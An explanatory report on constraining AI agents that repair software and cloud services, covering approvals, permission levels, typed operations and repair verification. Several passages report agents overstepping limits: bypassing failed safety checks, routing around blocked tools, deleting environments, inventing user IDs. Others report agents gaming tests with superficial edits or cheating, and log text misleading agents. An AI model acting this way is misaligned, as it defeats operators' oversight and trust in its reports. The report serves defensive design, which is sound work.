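Only people with the Administrator role can approve actions. Microsoft gives the example of a junior engineer who asks why an application keeps losing its connection. The agent finds an invalid storage setting. The engineer tells it to fix the problem, and the agent drafts a plan to correct the setting and restart the application. Because the engineer cannot approve the plan, the agent sends it to an Administrator. Once the Administrator approves it, the agent makes the change using its own account.

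Scheduled tasks may leave a gap in this division. According to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, Standard Users (the engineer's role) can create scheduled tasks, which run in Autonomous mode by default. Unless another check prevents it, a person who is not allowed to approve a restart could schedule one on a Privileged agent.

Every Azure SRE Agent receives a role that lets it close alerts and change monitoring settings, so even a Reader-level agent can make some changes before it borrows any permissions. Later checks rely on those alerts and settings.

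When the agent's own account lacks a permission, the agent can borrow an Administrator's. It shows the Administrator the command that failed and asks to rerun it with that person's permissions. The button reads "Grant permissions" instead of "Approve action". Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* says the agent borrows the permissions briefly and returns to its own account after the operation. Elsewhere, Microsoft describes an exception for a "deep investigation", in which the agent reuses the Administrator's token for every operation until the investigation ends, but not in other tasks.

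A Reader agent that can borrow permissions is read-only until an Administrator approves. It may then be able to do whatever the Administrator can do, which could be more than the Privileged level would have allowed. In a deep investigation, the Administrator sees one command, but the agent can use the borrowed permissions for others. The same agent read the logs, so if any text in them misled it, it can now act on that text with an Administrator's permissions. The protection provided by the separate account therefore depends on the Administrator's judgment.

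At its 2026 Ignite conference, Microsoft also presented a version without this weakness, a debugging session that anyone can open from an application's page in Azure. The agent can read only what the user has permission to see, and it asks before reading anything. It only proposes fixes, so the user has to make them. The user's credentials stay in the browser.

### What an approval has to fix

An approval permits one stated action, and it is more useful when it states that action exactly. Suppose the owner of the broken OpenClaw assistant approves a request to "correct the port". That approval would let the agent write either 18789 or 19001. A better request would be to change the port to 19001 in a specific version of the settings file. The approval would then no longer apply if anyone edited the file before the agent made the change.

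Jing built a system of this kind and attacked it. In the first version, an approval covered only a description of the action, so an attacker could get a harmless file approved and replace it before it ran. The corrected version records a fingerprint of the file's exact contents and checks it again just before the file runs. Another version accepted the same approval twice, so Jing made each approval valid for one use. He found both flaws by running attacks, after a design review had missed them. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher who wrote the tests himself, so it is weaker evidence of how often such flaws occur than of the fact that they can.

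An approval also needs an expiry time, because conditions change. A restart that would have been harmless at noon may interrupt a backup if it runs at midnight. In rescue mode, OpenClaw's emergency mode for repairs by message, a change awaiting approval expires after 15 minutes. According to the OpenClaw documentation, each approval works only once, even if the attempt fails. If the owner sends a newer rescue command, the older plan lapses, so a late "yes" cannot start the old repair.

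The system also has to confirm that approval came from the user. OpenClaw's built-in agent talks with its user in ordinary language, but the developers do not let the same model judge whether the user has agreed. A model misled by a log entry can therefore propose a bad change but cannot also decide that the user wanted it. Ordinary code compares the user's reply with a fixed list of phrases such as "yes" and "go ahead". If the reply is not on the list, a separate model call may classify it, using only the reply and the pending proposal. If the answer is still unclear, the agent makes no change and asks again.

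When an ordinary assistant requests a change on a user's behalf, for example during a WhatsApp conversation, OpenClaw requires the owner to approve it in OpenClaw's own control screen or run it directly on the machine. Replying "yes" in the conversation does not count as approval. If it did, anyone who could write in the chat could approve changes to the installation.

These rules cover only actions taken through the built-in agent. Rescue mode is available only on installations where the ordinary assistant can already run any command without asking, so a misled assistant there may be able to act without going through that agent.

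Even a precise approval can miss harm that builds up over several steps. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested approval systems for agents that make payments, among other tasks. When the rules required approval only for large amounts, an attack that split a payment into small pieces succeeded every time. A limit on the total stopped the attack. A repair agent could do something similar by loosening one harmless-looking setting after another, so an approval rule should also account for the agent's earlier changes.

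### The Kiro disruption

In December 2025, a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours after engineers allowed Kiro, the company's own AI coding tool, to make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. The accounts do not establish that Kiro was repairing a fault, but a repair agent with the same permissions could have done the same thing.

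Amazon disputes this account and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also says the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

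Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions, according to passages of the newspaper's report reposted as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected.

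The two sides disagree more about blame than about what happened. If Amazon is right, an account had broader permissions than it should have had, and a tool inherited and used them. The argument for separation holds whether the tool or the engineer made the mistake. One of Amazon's new safeguards, mandatory peer review for access to production systems, also fits this argument.

Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal Amazon documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference to AI was removed before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause.

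### The case against relying on approval

Mehta accepts requiring human approval for irreversible actions with serious consequences, but he argues that approval is a poor general safeguard. People who must approve every meaningful action are still operating the system themselves, while approving only the overall plan leaves all later actions unchecked.

Microsoft's alternative is to restrict the agent's environment. The model's commands run in a small virtual machine that cannot reach the program controlling the agent, and outgoing connections fail unless the owner has permitted them. Passwords and keys stay outside the machine. A tool inside it receives a placeholder, which a program at the boundary exchanges for a real credential that works for one call, one destination and one operation. A sound approval has much the same restrictions, but here ordinary code enforces them every time, without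 the fatigue that affects human approvers. This design separates the agent from the power to act more thoroughly than Azure's permission levels do, although the article's title sounds like an attack on separation.

Jing's results also support this. Once the approval rules were in place, adding a sandbox (an operating-system barrier around the agent) stopped about three quarters of the attacks that still succeeded. The full system also refused roughly one legitimate task in nine, mostly because the sandbox allowed changes in fewer places than the rules did.

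Restricting an agent's environment does not ensure that a permitted action is a good idea. Microsoft once told its agent to shut down certain virtual machines, but only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier case in which shutting down had been safe. Using credentials that were valid throughout, it then went ahead by a route that the approval policy did not cover.

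Microsoft is now building a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence is, and sends only risky actions to a person. Mehta calls this the least settled part of the design. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found in May that this kind of screening was the only approach claimed to offer both strong security and few interruptions, and that no product used it.

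Approval also takes time. If an alert triggers a Reader-level Azure agent at three in the morning, the agent can have a diagnosis ready within minutes and then wait hours for an Administrator while the service stays down. An owner has to weigh the harm from those hours of downtime against the damage a wrong change could do. Waiting may do more harm than a bad restart if the service is a public website, but for a database, a few hours offline are usually better than an irreversible deletion.

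The most serious problem is that people approve requests without reading them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 people about their habits before a small study. Only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to make the requests go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the users had switched on a mode that allows everything. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a careful reader could not have judged it.

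Microsoft advises owners to start in Review mode, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and switch to Autonomous mode for the patterns they consistently approve. But *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, so a month of quick approvals is weak evidence that the agent was right. Owners could get better evidence by checking whether the failure went away after each approved change and whether anything else broke.

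In a Microsoft demonstration in February 2026, a web application could not reach its database because someone had disabled public access to the database server. The agent re-enabled public access and added a firewall rule, and the people involved contributed "just approval clicks". The disabled setting was the fault in this case, but in a real company a security team might have disabled it on purpose after an attack, and the same quick approval would undo their work. A useful approval request would show who changed the setting and when, and that the repair opens the database to connections from the internet.

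Fewer requests would give people more time for each one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that letting commands run without approval inside a sandbox cut requests in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. *Options, Not Clicks* instead limited "Always Allow" to a specific boundary rather than everything a tool can do. Participants then granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often, and each one exposed less. *Approve What, Exactly?* cautions, based on a simulation that had to assume approvers' fatigue, that removing requests helps only if those that remain are the ones that matter.

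An owner with limited attention should therefore reserve approvals for changes that are hard to reverse or that widen access, and rely on separate accounts and a restricted environment for the rest. Both methods depend on the owner knowing every way the agent can produce a given effect. Microsoft recently found that when an action was blocked in one tool, its agent could still perform it through another channel that skipped the checks.

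## Limits on commands written by the model

An account with few permissions can still run many commands that have nothing to do with the failure at hand. An owner can narrow the choice further by restricting the commands themselves. A model-authored command is text that a language model composes and a machine then runs, often through a shell, the program that carries out typed instructions on a computer. The main restrictions, from loosest to tightest, are:

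| Restriction | What it guarantees | What it cannot express | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free shell access | Nothing beyond the limits of the account and its environment | Any difference between a repair and an accident | The agent changes the wrong thing, or too much |
| List of forbidden commands | The listed commands will not run through the tool that checks the list | A ban on an effect, such as losing data | Another command or another tool has the same effect |
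| List of permitted commands | A command that nobody listed will not run | A repair that nobody foresaw | An entry covers more than its author intended |
| Typed operations with checked parameters | Every action comes from a fixed list, with values that passed the checks | A repair outside the list | The model picks a valid operation that does not fit the fault, or one parameter reaches too far |
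| Exact grammar without a model | No model decides what a command means | A request in ordinary language | A person types a valid command that does not fit the fault |

### One request under each restriction

Suppose an owner tells a repair agent, "the service is out of memory, fix it". *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* gives an example that would fit this request. A new release of a payment service stores objects in a cache with no size limit. As memory fills, payments slow down, the checkout service retries them, and the retries add to the load. Restarting the payment service may help for a while, but going back to the previous release removes the cause.

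With free shell access, the agent can do the whole job, from measuring memory and comparing the releases to restoring the old one and even correcting the code. It can also kill whichever process uses the most memory, which might be the database. The request does not name the service or define a fix, so the agent has to ask or guess.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents on 69 routine operations tasks, based on documented incidents and the behaviour of real tools. They worded each task in 32 ways, from fully explicit to vague. Five combinations of agent and model worked in isolated containers without asking for confirmation, and ordinary code compared the system before and after. In 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs where agents acted, they changed the wrong object, did more than the task needed, or both. Most wrong targets came from instructions that could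 refer to several objects, such as "the old one". Agents were barely more reluctant to act when the wording placed the task on a shared or production system. Most of the prompts were vague by design, so these figures do not estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary work.

A list of forbidden commands might contain every command that deletes something. The agent could then no longer delete the payment service, but it could still stop the memory errors by reducing the service's running copies to zero.

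A list of permitted commands could have three entries: show memory use, restart the payment service, and return it to its previous release. These are enough for this fault and keep the agent from touching the database. None of them would help, though, if the cause were a memory limit set too low. An owner who writes `restart *` instead also lets the agent restart the database. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety*, a guide for developers who use the company's agent, warns that broad patterns such as `git *` increase the agent's autonomy. Permitting a program that can run other programs, such as Python, gives the agent almost as much freedom as an unrestricted shell.

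With typed operations, the model fills in a form instead of writing a command. For example, `set_memory_limit` might take a service name and a number of megabytes. Ordinary code checks that the service exists, that the agent is responsible for it and that the machine has enough spare memory. The model cannot attach a second command to the number, because the code rejects anything that isn't a number. But raising the payment service's limit would pass every check, and the cache would still grow to fill the extra memory.

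Models often choose invalid repairs even when they select from a fixed list. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) staged 302 failures in a demonstration shop running on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. They gave each method the shop's records and asked it for an operation and a target that were allowed for that failure. The strongest language-model methods named the faulty service in 91.4 to 99.7% of cases but chose a valid repair in only 36.8 to 60.3%. Even when methods identified both the service and the type of fault, they chose an invalid repair 39.5 to 62.0% of the time.

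Faults in memory, web traffic and network name lookup were among the worst. A memory shortage may require changing a resource setting, but a model might instead add capacity to an unrelated component. Qi and colleagues built their answer key from the faults they had injected, so it may exclude some unusual repairs that would have worked. They also tried one Qwen model's 302 choices on the live shop, and 146 were both valid and effective. A fixed list can limit the damage from a wrong choice, but the choice still depends on the model.

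Under an exact grammar, the software accepts only fixed commands and rejects any other sentence the owner types. The owner has to know whether to restart or return to the previous release, and type the matching command. OpenClaw's rescue mode works this way. Text planted in a log can still mislead the owner, though it can't affect the parser, which never reads the log. A read-only agent could diagnose the fault and suggest the exact command, but the owner then gains little from the grammar unless they check the suggestion before typing it.

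### Azure SRE Agent and the ban on deletion

According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, Azure SRE Agent can run almost any operation in Azure's command-line tool, `az`, that its account permits. Microsoft presents this as an advantage over scripts, which do the same thing whatever the circumstances. The agent can respond to one memory problem with a restart and to another by adding capacity.

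Four rules apply to the commands:

- The agent never runs `delete` or `remove` commands, and sends users to Azure's web portal for deletions.
- It runs no commands for Key Vault, Azure's store of passwords and keys.
- It looks for a management lock before it changes a resource, and cannot modify a resource with a read-only lock.
- It checks that any subscription ID in a command has the right format. A subscription is a unit in which Azure groups a customer's resources.

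Blocking deletion prevents the most direct accident. A similar rule might have stopped Amazon's Kiro from deleting an environment to recreate it. But an agent can also destroy data without a delete command. It can overwrite a setting without saving the old value, or shorten how long a system keeps its records, which causes the system to delete the older ones.

Microsoft could add these commands to the forbidden list, but that would also block useful repairs. A full disk is a good reason to keep logs for less time, and Ji and colleagues include this among their routine tasks. Whether the command fixes a problem or deletes logs someone needs depends on which logs they are and who uses them, and the text of the command does not contain that information.

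The Key Vault rule has a similar gap because it protects secrets in Key Vault but not a password that a developer left in an application's ordinary settings. Microsoft also lists `az role assignment create`, which gives an account new permissions, among the changes the agent can make. Microsoft says that only the permissions of the agent's own account constrain its actions. If those permissions include granting access, the agent may be able to expand its own permissions.

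Locks apply to the resource itself, so they work without a list of every dangerous verb. Once the owner puts a read-only lock on a resource, the agent cannot modify it through any `az` command, whatever the agent's permission level or run mode. The lock also prevents the agent from repairing that resource.

Owners can also write their own rules. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes patterns that match a tool's name and a command's text. A pattern that denies deletion in shell commands also covers the tools for Azure and Kubernetes commands, but not the agent's Python tool, which needs a separate rule. Salesforce's command rules apply only to the shell, and other controls govern file edits.

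In OpenClaw, one list of forbidden commands applies to other machines connected to the Gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, this list matches exact command names, such as `system.run`, and ignores the shell text inside the command. An owner can therefore use it to ban all shell commands on a connected Mac, but has to use the Mac's own approval settings to ban only a particular kind.

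The agent in Microsoft's example of a memory failure needs only read access and one typed operation, `restart_service`. An alert reports high memory use on a web service. The agent finds that memory has reached 94% after climbing for two hours, that nobody has released new code recently, and that a restart solved a similar problem before. It proposes another restart, a person approves, and memory falls to 42%. The example doesn't identify why memory climbed, and if the service leaks memory, the alert will probably come back.

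### OpenClaw's single tool

OpenClaw's built-in agent takes the narrow approach. Its ordinary assistants can have a shell, if the owner allows it, but the agent for setup and repair cannot. According to OpenClaw's documentation from November 2026, a repair request goes through these steps:

1. The user describes the problem in ordinary language. The model has a single working tool, called `openclaw`, which offers only typed operations.
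2. The model chooses an operation and fills in its parameters, for example `config set gateway.port 19001`.
3. Reads run at once, and changes wait for approval.
4. Ordinary code makes the approved change and validates the settings again. If this produces an error, the model may propose one correction, which needs a fresh approval.
5. OpenClaw logs the change. For a change to the settings, the log names the setting but not its value, which keeps secrets out. Read-only operations leave no entry.

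Restricting the model to the `openclaw` tool works only if the model cannot reach other tools. OpenClaw often runs its model inside another company's program, and some of these programs have their own tools. Claude Code, for instance, can normally run shell commands and edit files, so OpenClaw starts it with those tools switched off and only the `openclaw` tool connected. If a program's tools are always on, or if OpenClaw does not know what they are, OpenClaw rejects the program before sending the model any request.

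Refusing unknown programs is a sensible default because the owner discovers the problem during setup rather than during a repair. OpenClaw still depends on each program to switch off its tools when instructed. If a program failed to do so, the model would still have access to them.

The limits described so far are part of OpenClaw's design. Its developers have an automated test in which a stand-in for Claude receives a loosely worded request, and the software turns it into a typed setup operation. They note that the test does not cover the conversation, the tool and the approvals working together. The test provides some evidence that the operations work, but very little about how the agent behaves when a log entry or a user misleads it.

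In June, according to OpenClaw's manual, ordinary code tried to parse each request and called the model only when parsing failed. The model then translated the request into a typed command, which OpenClaw displayed before running anything. In the later design, even text that looks like an exact command goes to the model, except for commands that set passwords and keys. This makes the agent easier to talk to, but the model can miscopy a number that the owner typed correctly, so the owner has to check the number again in the approval request.

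### Why parameters matter as much as operations

The operation `config set` takes the name of a setting and a new value. According to OpenClaw's documentation, in August it could change any setting that a user could, apart from a short list of protected ones. It could change the Gateway's port and the settings that control who may log in to the Gateway. The same operation could therefore repair the invented failure from the start of this report or weaken the password protection. A list that gives only the names of permitted operations does not distinguish between these two uses.

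In the extreme case, a typed operation can give the model unrestricted shell access. OpenClaw describes every tool its assistants use as "a typed function", and its examples include `exec`, which runs shell commands. The parameter of `exec` is typed as text, so checking its type confirms only that the model wrote text.

Useful checks ask more of a parameter. For a change to the port, code could check that:

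- the value is a number
- the number lies in the range that ports can have
- no other program on the machine is using it
- the owner's other programs expect the Gateway there

A validator that uses only the format of the settings file can perform the first two checks. It would have caught the word in the port setting, but it would accept a valid port that the other programs don't use. The last two checks need information about the machine and its history, and somebody has to write code that collects it.

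Such code is easier to write for a narrow operation, because the programmer knows what the parameter means. OpenClaw's separate operation for choosing the assistant's default model sends a real request to the new model before saving the choice. A change made through `config set` isn't tested this way, so the file can pass validation even if the key in it is wrong.

Identifiers need a similar check against the real world. Azure's format check catches a garbled subscription ID, but not a valid ID for the wrong subscription. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah and Sah (2026) found that two small open models often made up user IDs in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The models did this to get past a step where they had to establish who the customer was before acting. Code can prevent this by comparing the model's ID with the one obtained at login, or by filling in the ID without the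 model.

The best recent evidence on parameters comes from repairs to running software. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, put faults into working copies of business applications and gave agents narrow permissions to repair them. They ran 3,000 trials across 20 tasks, and the best configuration of model and effort passed 64.3%. In 448 of the 1,948 failed trials, the agent had changed a setting that the task did not permit. The researchers had a record of the setting in 439 of these:

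| What the agent changed | Failed trials |
|---|---|
| A setting in a different part of the system from the fault | 261 |
| A neighbouring setting in the right part | 70 |
| The right setting, but beyond its limit | 57 |
| A protected setting of the database server | 51 |

The agents' permissions were narrow but still allowed these changes, which the graders found afterwards. A list of permitted settings could have blocked 382 of them. Only a check on the value could have blocked the 57 in which the agent chose the right setting but gave it the wrong value, such as a pool of database connections larger than the task allowed.

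These checks would not have turned all 439 trials into successes, because refusing a bad change does not produce the right one. They might have helped in some trials, since the graders' checks were hidden from the agents, and an agent that didn't know the permitted range could have learned it from an error message that included it.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends putting such checks in a broker, a program between the agent and the system. Each tool would declare which inputs it accepts, which account it runs under and what kind of side effects it has. The broker would check the parameters and remove secrets before anything runs. An owner could then read and change the rules in one place instead of in each tool, provided that every tool goes through the broker.

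### Failures outside the vocabulary

A fixed list of operations includes only the repairs that somebody anticipated. The payment service's fault is easy to cover because returning to an earlier release is a common repair. If every release had let the cache grow without limit, there would be no good version to return to. An agent with only `restart_service` and `set_memory_limit` could keep the service running for a few more hours at a time, but somebody would have to fix the code.

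Fu and colleagues build this limit into their tasks. When they plant a fault in a program's code, an agent confined to operators' controls can only work around it. To remove the fault, an agent needs wider access that lets it edit and rebuild one selected service. Tasks with different access also differ in other ways, such as the application and the type of fault, so comparing their pass rates would not isolate the effect of a restriction.

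An unexpected combination of faults may also require two changes that take effect together, such as moving the Gateway to a new port and updating the port another program uses to reach it. Each typed operation may be safe by itself, but if the list contains only the operation for the first change, the agent can complete half of the repair and leave the system worse off.

An agent can still fail at a task after its wrong actions are blocked. In Sah and Sah's tests, the strictest setup intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. The interventions also made the conversations longer and more expensive. The tests involved customer service rather than repair, and larger models would probably recover better from a refusal. Still, the results suggest that an owner should judge a restriction by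 how many repairs succeed under it as well as how many actions it stops.

A system limited to a small set of commands can leave the remaining work to people. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* examined 22 operations systems that use language models and found only two that could make changes, both within tight limits. One of them, Nissist, carries out the steps in a repair guide that its software supports and passes the other steps to the engineer on duty. Its developers tested it with 20 engineers and five incidents, but this study cannot establish how Nissist would affect outages in real use.

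A small set of commands also makes results easier to measure. The survey's only controlled evidence from production concerns Narya, an older system that predicts virtual machine failures and chooses preventive actions from a limited set, without using a language model. Its developers compared outcomes over fifteen months. According to the survey, the evidence is strong because the actions and conditions were narrow. An owner can count how often `restart_service` fixed a memory failure, but this is harder when an agent with unrestricted shell access may write a different command each time.

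### What happens when operators widen the list

Every failure that the agent could not repair is a reason to add to what it can do, and OpenClaw is an example of how far this can go. In August, the owner had to approve each change that an ordinary assistant requested from the built-in agent. By November, permitted changes applied automatically by default if the assistant was working with "Full Access". An owner can also grant an assistant standing permission for changes. The operations are still typed, but according to the documentation, this permission can authorise a change that lets code run on the machine, even if the owner has denied the assistant the tools for running commands.

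Installing a plugin widens the vocabulary further because a plugin is new code. According to the November documentation, an ordinary assistant can install plugins when a user requests it from a messaging app, including plugins from npm (a public library of JavaScript packages) and remote code repositories. OpenClaw prompts the user to acknowledge sources outside its own catalogue, and some plugins need a further approval of what they can do. OpenClaw advises owners to treat any installed plugin as trusted code. Checking the parameters of the install operation cannot establish what that code will do later.

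According to Microsoft, any user of Azure's agent can add a rule that allows a tool in one conversation, and the tool then runs without approval even in Review mode. Such a rule cannot override a ban that an administrator has set for the whole agent, but an administrator's own script can, and Azure logs each time it does. These exceptions are useful during an outage, but they also mean that the list of rules an owner last reviewed may not match what the agent can currently do.

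Operators can usually meet a new need with a narrower addition than a wildcard or a general `run_script` operation. If the agent keeps failing on leaks like the one in the payment service, they can add `return_to_previous_release`, restrict it to named services and have it check that an earlier release exists. This takes longer to write and test, but the extra work is worthwhile if the failure recurs. When a failure happens only once, handing the diagnosis to a person takes less work and leaves the agent's powers unchanged.

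## Testing a repair and undoing it

An agent limited to a few narrow operations can still choose the wrong one, so somebody has to check whether a repair worked and reverse it if it didn't. But "worked" can mean four things. In the earlier example, the agent replaces the bad port setting with OpenClaw's default, 18789, although the owner had been using 19001.

- The command finishes. `config set gateway.port 18789` ends without an error.
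- The change passes its tests, because the validator accepts the new file.
- The change is not correct, because the owner's other programs still look for the Gateway on 19001.
- The service recovers only in part. After a restart the assistant answers WhatsApp messages, but the other programs still can't reach it.

None of these guarantees the next. A correct file does nothing until the Gateway reads it, and a service can recover for reasons unrelated to the change.

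### Patches that pass and are wrong

Researchers who study automatic repair call a patch plausible if it passes every available test, and correct if it removes the fault without breaking anything else. GenProg, a 2009 program that repaired C code by rearranging existing statements, accepted any plausible patch. In a larger trial later, its developers reported patches for 55 of 105 bugs.

In 2015 Zichao Qi, Fan Long and two colleagues at MIT re-examined the GenProg patches and found correct ones for only two of the bugs. Most of the patches didn't even produce correct output on the test inputs. They had passed because some test scripts checked only that the program exited normally. The overwhelming majority of the patches were equivalent to deleting a feature. The MIT researchers then built Kali, a program that could only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches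 as GenProg.

A test for a bug usually checks that the bad behaviour has stopped, so deleting the feature that caused the bug will pass unless another test covers that feature.

Language models have far more programming knowledge than GenProg had, but they can also produce patches aimed only at passing the tests. *Learning from Repair Experience* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on GPT-5-mini that tried to close a security hole in some JavaScript code for PDF files. The code built a shell command by adding the file's path to the word `pdfinfo`, so a path that contained shell instructions could run them. After running into several obstacles in its environment, the agent began making superficial edits meant only to satisfy the tests. The correct patch passes the program's name and the path separately, so no shell interprets the path. The agent took this approach once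 the researchers gave it notes from a similar earlier repair.

A patch can also remove the measured symptom without fixing the fault. In an example from Sentry's *Your agent can't fix what it can't see*, a shop's checkout times out on payments that take longer than 30 seconds. Sentry, which sells error monitoring, says an agent with only the error message would retry the payment or raise the time limit. The cause is in another service, where a database update removed an index and slowed a stock query from 200 milliseconds to 28 seconds. With a higher limit, the error would disappear and a test for it would pass, but customers would still wait half a minute to pay.

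In *Background Coding Agents* (2025), engineers at the music service Spotify rank three ways their coding agent can fail. Producing no change is a minor annoyance, and producing one that fails the automatic checks is frustrating. The most serious error is a change that passes the checks but is functionally wrong. Reviewers have trouble spotting such changes across thousands of components, and one that gets through could break the live service. One reason for these errors is that some components have few tests or none.

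### Tests that are themselves faulty

The tests can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real projects, and people checked them before release. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed to solve, and at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The share in the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that models failed. Its 2026 audit of another set, SWE-bench Pro, also found many faulty tests.

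For a repair agent, a failed test is therefore not proof of a bad repair. An agent told to keep trying until every test passes may discard the right patch, or add odd behaviour just to pass a faulty test. Running the tests both before and after the repair helps a little, since a test that fails both times may be unrelated to the change. When a test that used to pass now fails, somebody still has to decide whether the test or the repair is wrong. Most projects have also had far less scrutiny than these benchmarks.

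Agents can also pass a test without doing the work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026 it reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varies by a large factor depending on how it scores runs in which the model cheated. When such a model passes a test, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how the model passed.

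The owner can make cheating harder by keeping the tests, and the program that runs them, where the agent can't change them. In self-repair this takes deliberate effort, because an agent that can edit its own code can often edit the tests stored beside it. The owner can also keep some tests hidden from the agent.

The code that connects an agent to its model is often poorly tested. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, cites an analysis of 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks for building multi-agent systems, in which only 47% of the fixes to model-integration code came with tests. A self-repairing agent that breaks this code may lose its connection to the model, and existing tests may not catch the mistake.

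### Failures that come and go

A single test run reveals little when the failure is intermittent. Cash App, a payments app owned by Block, has a financial assistant called Moneybot that runs on language models. In one failure, a customer asked about wire transfers and then whether their account was personal or business. Moneybot replied that it was personal, but it had guessed from the conversation without looking up the account. Given the same questions again, it sometimes looks up the account and sometimes guesses.

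Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Autohealing Moneybot*, describe how Block repairs such failures with one coordinating agent and six specialised ones:

1. A "reproducer" reads the failed conversation and writes an invented one that should trigger the same fault. It runs this ten times against a test account in a separate copy of the service. If the fault appears only once, it extends the baseline to twenty runs. If the fault never appears, the process stops and a person reviews the report.
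2. A "diagnoser" looks for likely causes at the same time.
3. A "fixer" writes a candidate repair.
4. A "verifier" repeats the conversation as many times as in the baseline and compares the failure rates. If the improvement is too small, the fixer has to try a meaningfully different approach, up to a fixed limit.
5. A "publisher" proposes the change to the engineers with the results attached, and a further agent responds to automated review comments for a limited number of rounds.

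Another language model grades the replies, because simple text comparison can't. To pass the test for the account fault, Moneybot must not state or imply the account type unless a tool returned it during the conversation. A reply that sends the customer to their profile settings passes. An assistant that refused every question about accounts would pass too, much as GenProg's deletions did, so a second test would have to check that Moneybot still gives the account type when a tool has supplied it.

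In about three months, the system helped produce more than 40 verified fixes and showed that more than 100 reported failures no longer reproduced. These are Block's own counts, and Nguyen and colleagues note that results will vary elsewhere.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an unrepaired fault shows up in 20% of runs. Each run then has a 0.8 chance of being clean, and the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is 0.8ⁿ. For ten runs this is about 0.107, so a useless repair would pass all ten roughly one time in nine. The chance falls to 0.055 with 13 runs and 0.044 with 14, so it takes at least 14 clean runs to keep a useless repair's chance of passing below 5%.

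For a fault that appears with probability *p*, the number needed is the smallest *n* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* is below 0.05:

| Share of runs in which the unrepaired fault appears | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Checking whether a rare fault has been repaired takes many runs. Each of Moneybot's runs is a full conversation, and Nguyen and colleagues say they want a reliable conclusion from as few as possible. The 5% is the chance of seeing only clean runs if the repair did nothing, but it is easy to misread as the chance that the repair did nothing.

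The table assumes a known fault rate, but ten baseline runs give only a rough estimate of it. Suppose the fault appears in two of ten runs before the repair and none of ten after it. If the repair had no effect, those two failures were equally likely to fall anywhere among the twenty runs. The chance that both landed in the first ten is 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24%. With four failures in the first ten and none in the second, the chance drops to about 4%. Ten runs before the repair and ten after are therefore enough to test it when the fault appears in about half of all conversations, but they give only weak evidence when it appears in a fifth.

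The same arithmetic applies to reported faults that no longer reproduce. A fault that still affects 10% of conversations has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten runs. After ten clean runs, a person should therefore read "not reproducible" as "less common than we thought" and keep the report on file so that a second complaint reopens it.

Trying several repairs weakens the test further. If three useless repairs each have a 4.4% chance of producing 14 clean runs, the chance that at least one of them does is about 13%. Retesting the winning repair on runs that weren't used to choose it fixes this problem.

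The runs must also be independent. If the fault appears only when a server is busy, fourteen runs in one quiet minute give little more evidence than a single run. If a model grades the replies and misses half of all failures, a fault that occurs in 20% of runs will be detected in only 10%, so testing for it takes 29 clean runs instead of 14.

### Whether the service has recovered

A repair that passes tests on a copy must still be checked on the running service. In MicroRemed, the benchmark of repair scripts, ordinary code checks only whether the fault the researchers injected is gone. Zhang and colleagues say this makes the verification 100% accurate, which is fair for that one question because the researchers know which fault they injected. In a real failure nobody has that knowledge, so no check can be as precise.

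Feedback from the check helped most on the hardest of the benchmark's three difficulty levels. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Plus wrote a script in one go, it repaired about 21% of the hard cases in each of two demonstration systems and 26% in the third. When it could probe the system, see whether its script had worked and try again, it repaired 31 to 38%. But on the medium cases in one system, a ticket-booking service, the rate fell slightly, from 33 to 31%. The larger Qwen3-Max repaired only 31% of cases overall when it could probe and retry in the same way.

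In the researchers' formal description of the method, each new script runs on the state the last one left. If the first script removes a setting the service needs, the second has to deal with both the original fault and the missing setting. The benchmark restores the system only after the whole attempt ends. A live service has no such reset unless the agent or its owner has arranged one.

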